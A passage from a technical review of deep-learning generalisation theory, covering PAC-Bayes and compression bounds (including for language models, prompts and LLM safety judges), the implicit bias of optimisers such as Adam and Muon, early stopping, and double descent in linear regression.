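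Unlike a bound based on the size of the hypothesis class, this one can be lower for true labels than for random ones. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them. At that file size, the limit in the last column is 90%, the error rate of guessing. A network trained on true labels can have a much smaller file, because the patterns in the labels take fewer bits to store than the labels themselves.

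### Distributions over models

Specifying one exact set of weights is wasteful if many nearby settings would do as well. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this waste by covering a distribution Q over models, which the learner may choose after seeing the data. The theorem goes back to work by David McAllester in the late 1990s. In the version given by Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, for a loss between 0 and 1 and a prior P fixed in advance, every Q satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

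E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R_S(h)] + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

E_Q is the average over models drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same models. It is zero if Q equals P, and large if Q concentrates on models that are improbable under the prior. If Q always returns the same model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the theorem is almost the same as the countable-hypothesis bound. If Q is the prior restricted to models that fit the training data, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood.

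Suppose the prior for a single weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is normal with mean 0.5. The divergence is 1.9 nats if Q's standard deviation is 0.1, and 6.5 nats if it is 0.001. A weight that tolerates more noise can have a wider Q and so adds less to the bound, which is one way to make the argument for flat minima precise.

The proof resembles that of the mutual-information bound. Let g(h) be the gap R(h) − R_S(h). For any t > 0, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

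t × E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^(tg)]

Because P does not depend on the sample, we can average the last expectation over samples separately for each model. This average is at most e^(t²/(8n)), so with probability at least 1 − δ the expectation itself is at most e^(t²/(8n))/δ. Dividing by t gives E_Q[g] ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/t + t/(8n). The best t would give the square root in the theorem without the factor 2√n, but it depends on Q, which the learner chooses after seeing the data. The factor 2√n makes the bound slightly looser but lets it hold for every Q at once.

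A sharper form of the theorem replaces the square root with a condition on the average training error r̂ and the average risk r:

r̂ ln(r̂/r) + (1 − r̂) ln((1 − r̂)/(1 − r)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

The new bound is the largest r that meets the condition. It is much lower than the square-root bound when the training error is small.

Both forms depend on the coordinates, because the divergence compares distributions over parameters rather than over functions. Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, each with a standard normal prior, and Q has standard deviations that are a tenth of its means. Setting the means to 10 and 0.1 gives exactly the same distribution over functions as setting both to 1, but the divergence is 54 nats in the first case and 4.6 nats in the second.

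Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, remove part of this dependence by searching for the rescaling with the lowest divergence. They prove that for the usual normal priors there is a single best rescaling, and that adjusting one unit at a time converges to it. On MNIST networks and a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million parameters, the search typically cut the divergence to a quarter and halved the bound, which made some vacuous bounds informative. Comparing the distributions over functions directly would give an even lower divergence, but they found no practical way to compute it.

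### From image classifiers to language models

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. According to Wilson, their bounds for MNIST were informative when the network had learned from the true labels and vacuous when the labels were noisy. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues guaranteed with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. They allowed the weights to change only along a limited number of directions, so that a short list of numbers determined every weight, and then rounded those numbers and compressed the result.

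Language models present a further difficulty because their log loss has no upper limit. In later work, Lotfi and colleagues limited it by mixing the model's probabilities with a small share of a uniform distribution over tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the share is 0.1% and there are 50,000 possible tokens, the loss is at most ln(50,000/0.001), or about 17.7 nats. The penalty in the bound is then about 17.7 times larger than for an error rate, and offsetting this requires a shorter description of the model or more data.

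The other difficulty is that neighbouring tokens are not independent. Lotfi and colleagues' first language-model bounds treated whole documents as the examples. In 2024 they found a way to count single tokens as data points, which greatly increased n and led to informative bounds for models with billions of parameters. In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues published bounds that, according to Wilson, are consistent with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss to its size and its amount of data. All these bounds concern the loss in predicting text.

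### Prompts, reasoning and safety judges

More recent bounds apply to the error rate of an existing language model after it has been adapted to a task. The original model is fixed in advance, so the penalty covers only the adaptation. Leaving the original model out of the penalty is valid only if that model was not trained on the examples used to compute the bound.

A prompt is a particularly short adaptation. In 2023, Victor Akinwande and colleagues used the probability that a language model assigns to a prompt as the prior. With plenty of data, their bounds were often within a few percentage points of the measured error. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried the method on 160 online comments that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had to classify as hate speech or not. They improved the prior by first telling the language model what the prompt was for. This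 raised the log-probability of one handwritten prompt from −39.6 to −26.9 and lowered the bound on its error from 82% to 64%.

The best bound was for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which has a log-probability of −17.4, equivalent to a file of 25 bits. With 90% confidence, its error is at most 46.8%, and the measured error was 11.2%. The reported 46.8% includes only half of the last term in the formula that Madras and colleagues state, and the full formula would give 61%. The 46.8% limit is still valid, because the sharper form of the PAC-Bayes theorem gives about 37% from the same data.

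An automatic search for the lowest bound had found this prompt. A search for the highest accuracy instead found a much longer prompt, with a log-probability of −83.3. The longer prompt made fewer errors than the short one on the training examples (8.7% against 13.1%) but more on the test set (14.1% against 11.2%). This is expected if the penalty prevents overfitting, but the confidence intervals of the test errors overlap.

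Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models trained by generating answers, checking them with a program, and making the successful answers more likely. The model samples its answers at random, so its success rate on a given question is uncertain. To handle this, they treated sampling as adding a particular kind of independent random noise to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total, which selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The noise does not depend on the model, so each answer is a fixed function of the question, the noise and the model, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 64 answers per question, the randomness in sampling answers increases the main penalty by only an eighth.

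The adaptation also has to be small. Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a standard method that freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The students' files took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, and the students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the numbers directly, without a teacher, gave bounds 15% lower on average. The bound applies whatever the training method, so the teacher's much larger file does not count towards it.

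The bounds cover students of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in four subjects. Their guaranteed accuracy was below their measured accuracy by about 11 points in mathematics, 8 in programming and in general knowledge, and 6 in writing database queries. It was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The database students had the largest files but also 2.5 million training questions, over five times as many as in mathematics. Under the three-level reward used in training for the database task, the guaranteed value was 0.56 and the measured value 0.64, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

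The tightest of these bounds are for language-model judges, which decide whether another model's response to a prompt is safe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, adapted five judges by learning as little as one number per layer, rounded to two bits, with a single scale for all layers. For a judge with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, the learned numbers and the scale take 80 bits. The table shows results for the judge Qwen3Guard 8B, with bounds that hold with 95% confidence.

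| Benchmark | Training examples | Guaranteed error of the compact judge | Measured error of the compact judge | Measured error with ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26.5% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8% | 15.1% | 11.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9% | 16.2% | 14.1% |

The bounds for ordinary LoRA were vacuous for every judge and benchmark, because its files of 0.8 million to 28 million bits were too large even for the 300,567 examples of BeaverTails. Coarser rounding shortens the file but can increase the training error. On average, two bits per number gave the best bounds on the two small benchmarks, and four bits gave the best bounds on the two large ones, where file length matters less.

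These guarantees hold only for new examples from the same source. Lamb and colleagues note that changing the monitored model, or even its system prompt, requires a new calculation.

### Comparison with a held-out test

A developer who only wants a guarantee can often get a better one by setting some examples aside. If an ordinary LoRA judge is trained on 634 of the Egida examples and makes errors on 10% of the other 158, Hoeffding's inequality limits its true error to about 20% with 95% confidence, well below the 36% for the compact judge. The developer can also keep the more accurate model. On BeaverTails, a held-out set of 30,000 examples would give a margin of 0.7 points, the same as the gap in the table.

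Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data can be too scarce to set some aside for testing. They also point out that a held-out bound depends only on the measured error and the number of examples, so it does not show which properties of a model help it to generalise. A bound based on description length may therefore be most useful for explaining why a model generalises.

### Wilson's case that the old theory is enough

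Wilson argues more broadly that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Under these bounds, a network that can fit random labels can still have a good guarantee when it fits true ones, provided that the fitted network is compressible. Compressibility gives a precise sense in which a network with millions of parameters can be simple. Wilson points out that the countable-hypothesis bound was already in a standard textbook, and that Zhang and colleagues gave PAC-Bayes only one sentence in the 2021 version of their paper.

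Wilson argues that larger networks do better because they can fit more patterns and, after training, can often be stored in less memory than smaller ones. Some recent bounds therefore become tighter as the number of parameters grows. Wilson does not think theory has explained everything about neural networks, and lists their ability to learn useful representations of data among the features that set them apart.

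One objection is that the bounds often apply to a compressed model rather than the one people use. Across the five judges and four benchmarks, the compact version's error rate was 2.1 to 16.4 points higher than the ordinary version's. Wilson answers that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, that being able to compress a network is itself informative, and that the latest bounds for language models do not require training in a restricted set of directions.

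Bazinet and colleagues offer a way to cover the original network f. They find a simpler stand-in h that has a good bound and measure how often the two disagree. Since f can be wrong only where h is wrong or the two give different answers,

R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr[f and h disagree]

Measuring disagreement requires new inputs but no labels. Bazinet and colleagues applied this to an unmodified ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10. A compressed stand-in, whose own bound was 20.2%, gave a bound of 35.1% on the network's error, with 99% confidence for each of the bound's two parts. A PAC-Bayes stand-in lowered the bound to 28.1%. Norm-based and partition-based bounds on the same network were either vacuous or about as high as the error rate of guessing.

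The bounds' treatment of learned information contributes little to the success of these stand-ins. Bazinet and colleagues first trained them on at least half of the training data and used the result to define the prior, which is valid because they computed the bound on the remaining data. The PAC-Bayes stand-in then had a divergence of only 1.6 nats, and the compressed stand-in hardly improved after this first stage. Their best result, a limit of 17.4%, came from a stand-in trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, with no penalty for its complexity. If the roughly 9,000 images used to measure disagreement had been labelled, testing the original network on them would have given a limit of about 7.4%.

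A deeper objection is that the bounds take the trained model as given. They show that a compressible network with a low training error will predict well, but they do not explain why gradient descent finds such a network among the many others in the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a similar problem about the data, arguing that the bounds are tight only if models that fit the data also have high prior weight.

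The measured bounds also rank some models in the wrong order. In every row of the judge table, ordinary LoRA has a vacuous bound but a lower measured error than the compact version. The theorem still holds, because it gives only an upper limit, and a much shorter, undiscovered description of the LoRA judge may exist. But the file sizes researchers can measure today do not explain why the more accurate judge generalises.

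Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. He suggests that flat solutions may take up a growing share of parameter space as networks get larger, and notes that trained larger networks have fewer directions in which a small change in the weights sharply raises the loss. Citing the guess-and-check experiments of Chiang and colleagues, he infers that good generalisation does not require a bias from the optimiser. Peleg and Hein later weakened that inference by finding that SGD clearly beats guess and check when SGD starts from ordinary initial weights.

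## Which of many minimisers the optimiser reaches

When many parameter settings minimise the training criterion equally well, the model that training returns depends on the optimiser, where it starts and when it stops.

Suppose we fit a linear model, starting from zero weights, to one example with input (1, 2) and target 5. The weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, which has infinitely many solutions. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent moves along that direction and reaches (1, 2). Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry and changes every weight by the same amount, so it moves along (1, 1) and, if its steps shrink, reaches (5/3, 5/3). Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient and reaches (0, 2.5). All three solutions have zero training error, but for the input (1, 0) they predict 1, 1.67 and 0 respectively.

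Each of these solutions is the smallest by a different measure. Gradient descent gives the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean length, sign descent the one with the smallest maximum absolute weight, and coordinate descent the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

### The smallest-norm solution in linear regression

For gradient descent, this holds with any number of examples. Let the inputs be x_1, …, x_n, and suppose that some weight vector fits all the targets exactly. The gradient of the squared error is a sum of multiples of the inputs, so if training starts from zero, the weights are always a combination of the inputs. With small enough steps, they converge to an exact fit w. If v is any other exact fit, then x_i·(v − w) = 0 for every i. The vector v − w is therefore at right angles to every combination of the inputs, including w itself, and by Pythagoras' theorem

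‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖²

So w is shorter than every other exact fit. Stochastic gradient descent has the same limit if it converges to an exact fit, because each of its steps also adds a multiple of an input. Momentum, which averages recent gradients, does not change the limit.

The starting point affects which exact fit gradient descent reaches. No step can change the part of the starting weights that is at right angles to all the inputs, so gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to where it began. From (2, −1), it reaches (3, 1) and predicts 3 for the input (1, 0). The units of the inputs also affect the result. If we double the unit of the second input, the example changes from (1, 2) to (1, 1), and gradient descent from zero reaches (2.5, 2.5), which predicts 2.5 for (1, 0).

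### Training after the last error has gone

Classification with the logistic loss has no exact minimiser when a linear classifier can separate the classes. Doubling the weights of a classifier that makes no errors always lowers the loss, so the weights grow for as long as training continues. Only their direction affects the predicted labels. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction tends to the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose smallest margin is largest relative to the length of its weight vector. After t steps, the weights are

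w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. For almost all datasets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. The theorem holds from any starting point, for small enough constant steps and smooth losses with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that it can fail for losses with heavier tails.

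For example, suppose the training set has nine copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), all labelled positive. With the exponential loss and very small steps from zero, the weights are w₁ = ln(1 + 9t) and w₂ = ln(1 + t), where t is the number of steps times the step size. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 1).

| t | Total training loss | Weights | w₂/w₁ | Label of the new input (−3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
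| 10 | 0.19 | (4.5, 2.4) | 0.53 | negative |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | (9.1, 6.9) | 0.76 | positive |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | (16.0, 13.8) | 0.86 | positive |

The classifier makes no training errors from the first step onwards, yet the label it assigns to (−3, 4) changes at about t = 725. The nine copies make w₁ larger than the other weight by an amount that approaches ln 9, about 2.2. Because both weights keep growing, the relative difference shrinks like 1/ln t, so halving it requires roughly squaring the training time.

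Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They recommend using the validation error rather than the loss to decide when to stop, since the loss on any misclassified example grows with the weights. The experiment is weaker evidence that further training helps once no training errors remain. By pass 400, the training error was 0.07% and the validation error 9.1%, so the remaining 3,600 passes reduced the validation error by only 0.2 percentage points.

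*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that when there are more input variables than examples, many directions separate the training data, but only some of them predict well. A large margin is useful here because margin bounds guarantee good predictions if the margin is large enough. But even the maximum-margin classifier has a small margin if the data allow no larger one.

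### A margin for each optimiser

Gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent are all forms of steepest descent. Each takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among steps of a given size, but they measure size with different norms. On separable data, steepest descent maximises the margin relative to the norm it uses.

A short argument shows why. Let γ be the largest value that the smallest margin can have when the weights have norm 1. Start from zero, use the average exponential loss over n examples, and take very small steps whose sizes add up to T. Moving in the maximum-margin direction would lower the loss L at a rate of at least γL, and steepest descent lowers it at least as fast. The loss is therefore at most e^(−γT). An example with margin m contributes e^(−m)/n to the loss, so every margin is at least γT − ln n. The norm of the weights is at most T, so the smallest margin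 divided by the norm is at least

γ − (ln n)/T

Each step of ordinary gradient descent has a length proportional to the size of the gradient, which shrinks roughly like 1/t after t steps. The total distance moved, T, therefore grows only like ln t, which gives the slow convergence rate found by Soudry and colleagues.

Adam, long the standard optimiser for neural networks, divides a running average of each gradient entry by the square root of a running average of its square. If the gradients change slowly, the result is close to their sign. Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole weight matrices. In its ideal form, it keeps the singular vectors of the averaged gradient matrix but sets all the nonzero singular values to 1.

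| Optimiser | Norm whose margin it maximises in the limit |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length of the weights |
| Coordinate descent | Sum of the absolute weights |
| Sign descent | Largest absolute weight (max-norm) |
| Adam without a stability constant | Largest absolute weight (max-norm) |
| Muon with exact singular values | Largest singular value (spectral norm) |
| Adam or Muon with a fixed stability constant | Euclidean length of the weights |

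The choice of optimiser can reverse a prediction. If the only training example is (1, 2), labelled positive, gradient descent converges to the direction (1, 2) and labels (3, −2) negative, while sign descent converges to the direction (1, 1) and labels (3, −2) positive.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves the result for Adam with two classes. The proof assumes a linear model, gradients computed on the full training set, step sizes that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, and an initial gradient with no zero entries. With step sizes proportional to t^(−2/3), the margin approaches its maximum at a rate of about t^(−1/3), far faster than 1/ln t. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends this to several classes and proves the corresponding results for sign descent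 and for spectral descent, which is ideal Muon without momentum.

For neural networks, the guarantees are weaker. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies networks whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all parameters are multiplied by c. The analysis assumes that the steps are infinitely small and that the direction of the parameters converges and has a positive margin. The limiting direction then satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but it may not have the largest margin. The main results require smooth networks, which rules out ordinary ReLU units.

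Small batches can also change the limit. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, constructed a case in which steepest descent without momentum fails to reach the maximum margin unless each step uses the full training set. With momentum, small batches come close to the maximum margin, and the remaining gap shrinks as the batches grow or the momentum average covers more steps. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) describes datasets on which Adam maximises the Euclidean margin when it uses one example at a time, but the max-norm margin when it uses the full training set.

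### Limits that training may never reach

Practical versions of Adam add a small constant ε, often 10^(−8), to the denominator of the update to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant and the steps become proportional to the gradient. This is why earlier work found that Adam with a positive ε eventually maximises the Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does.

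Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that when step sizes shrink like 1/√t, Adam's updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to (ln(1/ε))². At that point, the classifier still nearly maximises the max-norm margin. Its weights have grown to order ln(1/ε), so changing their direction requires moving them a comparable distance, and under gradient descent on separable data the distance moved grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Reaching a fixed Euclidean margin above that of every max-norm classifier therefore takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. Reducing ε from 10^(−4) to 10^(−8) quadruples the number of steps before updates become gradient-like, but roughly squares the number needed to reach that Euclidean margin.

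In experiments with Adam's ε set to 10^(−11), Adam's steps eventually differed from scaled gradient steps by only 6%, but 83% of the gap between the best max-norm classifier and the maximum Euclidean margin remained. The classifier's late change can raise or lower accuracy on new data, depending on the distribution.

Muon has a similar problem. The usual version divides the gradient by its length plus a constant of 10^(−7). It then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1, because computing them exactly is slow. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that this version also maximises the Euclidean margin in the limit, for linear classifiers trained on the full dataset with small enough constant steps. Near zero, the polynomial multiplies its input by about 3.44, so five applications multiply a tiny gradient by about 485 without changing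 its direction. With this constant, that happens only when gradients are around 10^(−10) or smaller.

Removing the constant does not restore the ideal behaviour. Wu and colleagues consider a single positive example, the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The Euclidean solution has diagonal entries in the ratio 2 to 1, and the spectral solution has equal entries. Without the constant, five applications of the polynomial give a ratio between 0.56 and 0.75, so the weaker entry gets the larger weight. Another polynomial recovers the spectral solution if the number of applications grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

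For both optimisers, the theoretical limit is therefore a poor guide to a training run of realistic length. For Adam, the max-norm result, which ignores ε, can describe such a run better than the infinite-training result that includes ε.

### How the starting scale decides between dense and sparse solutions

The size of the starting parameters can change the solution even if the optimiser and the initial function stay the same. In a model where each weight is a product, w = uv, a squared penalty on u and v favours sparse solutions. Without any penalty, small starting values have the same effect.

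Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to w. With very small steps, gradient descent changes u at the rate −gv and v at the rate −gu, so u² − v² never changes. Suppose that every weight starts with u = α and v = 0, which gives w = 0 for any α. The weight then changes at the rate

−g(u² + v²) = −g√(α⁴ + 4w²)

If α is large, the square root is close to α² for every weight, and training follows the same path as ordinary gradient descent on w. If α is small, the square root is soon close to 2|w|, so each weight grows at a rate proportional to its current size. The weight with the larger gradient grows faster early on and accounts for most of the fit.

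For the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the path is w₁ = (α²/2) sinh(τ) and w₂ = (α²/2) sinh(2τ), where τ increases until the equation holds.

| Starting value α | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 2.17 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 2.50 | 0.008 |

All four runs start from the same function and end with zero training error. Changing only the starting scale α moves the solution from the shortest weight vector to the sparse one with the smallest sum of absolute values. When the inputs are more alike, α must be much smaller to reach the sparse solution. For w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 5, an α of 0.01 still gives (1.18, 3.47), far from the sparse solution (0, 4.55).

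The effect of the starting values depends on the loss. With squared error, training stops at a finite solution that depends partly on them. With the exponential loss on separable data, the parameters grow without limit. Soudry and colleagues describe follow-up work on matrices written as products, in which the limiting direction does not depend on the starting values. The direction reached after any realistic amount of training may still depend on them.

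### Early stopping as a penalty

Stopping training before it converges also expresses a preference among solutions. In linear regression, this preference is close to that of a squared penalty. Choose coordinates in which the inputs are uncorrelated, let s be the average square of the input in one coordinate, and let b be the weight that minimises the training error there. After t steps of size η from zero, gradient descent on half the mean squared error gives the weight

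[1 − (1 − ηs)^t] b

Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² and minimising exactly gives

[s/(s + λ)] b

Both methods shrink b most where s is small. If we set λ = 1/(ηt), the two factors nearly agree when ηts is small. Assuming small steps, the factors at ηts = 0.1 are 0.095 for early stopping and 0.091 for the penalty. At 1, they are 0.63 and 0.50, and at 10 they are 1.00 and 0.91. The factors match exactly if the penalty can have a different strength in each coordinate.

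This shrinkage helps when the directions in which the inputs vary little contain more noise than signal. Suppose there are 100 examples with noise variance 1 and two coordinates with s = 1 and s = 0.01, each with a true weight of 0.5. Training to convergence gives an expected excess squared error of 0.020. Stopping at ηt = 10 reduces it to 0.012, because the second weight has barely moved and so has fitted little of the noise. If the true second weight is 3 instead, stopping at ηt = 10 raises the excess error from 0.020 to 0.084.

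### How much the optimiser matters in real networks

Many researchers once attributed the success of neural networks to the noise in stochastic gradient descent. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every step. It reached 95.68% validation accuracy, comparable to a strong baseline trained with small batches. They also removed the remaining randomness, which came from random changes to the images, and still got over 95%.

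With default settings, full-batch training did not fit the data well or predict well, so Geiping and colleagues took many more steps, limited the length of the gradient, and added an explicit penalty. They based the penalty on earlier analyses, which found that small-batch training behaves approximately like gradient descent on the loss plus a small multiple of the average squared length of the batch gradients.

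Wilson cites this experiment, along with guess and check, as evidence that good generalisation does not require a bias from stochastic optimisers. The experiment shows that batch noise is unnecessary. But Geiping and colleagues replaced the bias of that noise with a penalty, and full-batch gradient descent is itself biased towards some minimisers, as the linear examples show.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, found a much larger effect by varying the scale of the starting weights. They trained nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with a low learning rate and batches of 128. With stochastic gradient descent, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although training accuracy was above 99.5% throughout. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 hardly changed this gap. With Adam, AdamW (Adam with a form of weight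 decay) and Muon, test accuracy varied by only 4 to 5 points across the same scales.

These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer, so larger starting weights barely change the initial function. The larger weights mainly make each step smaller relative to the weights. The gap between optimisers may therefore come partly from how each responds to a poorly chosen step size. Das and colleagues also matched the runs on training accuracy, not training loss.

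With a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and random changes to the images, stochastic gradient descent reached 94.2% and the spread disappeared. Das and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to the starting scale depends on the whole training procedure, not just the optimiser.

Different optimisers can also lead a network to learn different features. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) trained small networks on a sequence of MNIST tasks. Networks trained with Shampoo, which rescales gradients using relations between weights, forgot earlier tasks less than those trained with Adam. Their internal representations also used fewer directions than those of networks trained with AdamW from the same starting point. Starting networks from the same point is a weaker control than matching their training loss, because one network may have learned the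 later tasks more thoroughly.

*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) uses the stricter control, comparing small language models at the same fine-tuning loss. Models pretrained with different optimisers lost different amounts of their original ability to predict text. Fine-tuning raised a small GPT-2 model's loss on the original kind of text by 4.20% when the model had been pretrained with Muon, and by 3.50% when it had been pretrained with a variant designed to avoid sharp minima. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports that, in models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW and Muon changed the weights in very different ways during fine-tuning, but neither caused systematically more forgetting. How much the model's predictions had changed was a better guide to forgetting than how much its weights had changed.

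The evidence that the optimiser has a strong effect is best where the rest of the procedure does not settle which minimiser is reached, as with the low learning rates of Das and colleagues or the very small training sets of Peleg and Hein. Evidence for a weak effect comes mostly from well-tuned procedures, whose penalties and altered images already favour some solutions. A developer with such a procedure may gain little accuracy by changing the optimiser, but two models with the same training loss can still differ in how well they predict and how much they forget.

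## When fitting the training data exactly does and does not harm prediction

A model that fits its training data exactly also fits any noise in the labels. Wilson quotes the older advice, from a standard statistics textbook by Trevor Hastie and colleagues, that a model which makes no errors on its training data has overfitted and can be expected to predict badly. This advice holds only for some models. In linear regression, an exact fit does little harm if the inputs vary slightly in a very large number of directions, because the model can then fit the noise with weights that hardly affect new predictions. For models that generate images, exactly minimising the training loss gives a useless model however clean the data are.

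### Bias and variance

The advice rests on a way of splitting up squared error. Imagine training the same algorithm on many different samples of size n. At an input x, let f̄(x) be its average prediction and f\*(x) the true mean of the label. The expected excess risk at x is

(f̄(x) − f\*(x))² + the variance of the prediction across samples

The first term is the squared bias. Rigid models tend to have high bias because they cannot match f\*. Flexible models can match it, but their predictions change with the noise in each sample.

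Nearest-neighbour regression predicts the average label of the k closest training examples. If the noise in each label has variance σ², the noise in the average has variance σ²/k. Raising k lowers this variance but increases the bias, because the average includes more distant examples. With k = 1, the method fits every training example exactly, and each prediction carries all the noise of one label. Its excess risk therefore approaches σ² rather than zero as the data grow. If k grows slowly with n, for instance as ln n, both the bias and the variance go to zero.

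The bias-variance decomposition is a mathematical identity, so it holds for every learner. But the assumption that variance keeps rising as a model gets more parameters is doubtful. Wilson calls the word "trade-off" a misnomer because a flexible model with a suitable penalty can have both low bias and low variance.

### The peak when parameters match examples

In double descent, the error on new data first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak, then falls again. Wilson traces the discovery back at least to 1989, although the name is thirty years younger. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact risk for linear regression with p independent standard normal features. When many weight vectors fit the data exactly, their learner takes the shortest, which is also the one gradient descent reaches from zero. With noise of variance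 1, the noise part of the excess risk is

p/(n − p − 1) if p ≤ n − 2

n/(p − n − 1) if p ≥ n + 2

It is infinite for the three values of p in between. When p is larger than n, there is also a bias of (1 − n/p)‖β‖², where β is the vector of true weights. The table assumes that there are 100 examples, that ‖β‖² = 10, and that the features used include every one with a nonzero true weight. The last column uses a standard large-sample formula for the best squared penalty.

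| Features | Noise part | Bias | Total excess risk | With the best squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| 95 | 23.75 | 0 | 23.75 | 2.49 |
| 105 | 25.00 | 0.48 | 25.48 | 2.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 9.00 | 9.11 | 9.10 |

The peak appears even with one example and one feature x. Fitting the example exactly means dividing the label, including its noise, by x, so an x of 0.01 multiplies the noise by 100. With one example and 100 features, the exact fit with the smallest norm spreads the noise over all the features, and the expected squared error in the weights is only 1/98. The same happens with 100 examples. When the number of features p is close to 100, some combination of features barely varies in the sample, so fitting the noise requires a huge weight on that combination. With 1,000 features, there are many exact fits, including some in which all the weights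 are small.

The bias arises because the shortest fit is a combination of the 100 training inputs, which span only 100 of the 1,000 dimensions, so on average it misses nine tenths of the squared length of β. The model with 1,000 features is barely better than always predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 10 here.

The second descent alone is therefore not a reason to prefer large models. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that when the features are independent, have equal variance and include every one that affects the outcome, the lowest risk always occurs with fewer features than examples. In this setting, a well-chosen squared penalty also beats the shortest exact fit at every model size and removes the peak.

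Extra features help when they carry information that the smaller model lacks. In one of Belkin and colleagues' examples, there are 40 training examples and 100 features, the true weights have a squared length of 1, and the noise variance is 0.04. If features are selected at random, using all 100 gives the lowest total risk, 0.67, compared with 1.04 for always predicting zero. But if the squared weights fall off like 1/j² and their order is known, using just the 14 most important features gives a risk of about 0.12.

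Hastie and colleagues also study features that are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. Each new feature adds information about the same variables, and the risk can keep falling as p grows beyond n. With enough features, the best penalty is close to zero, so an exact fit predicts about as well as the best penalised fit. Hastie and colleagues consider this case closer to what researchers see in neural networks.

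### Directions that can absorb the noise

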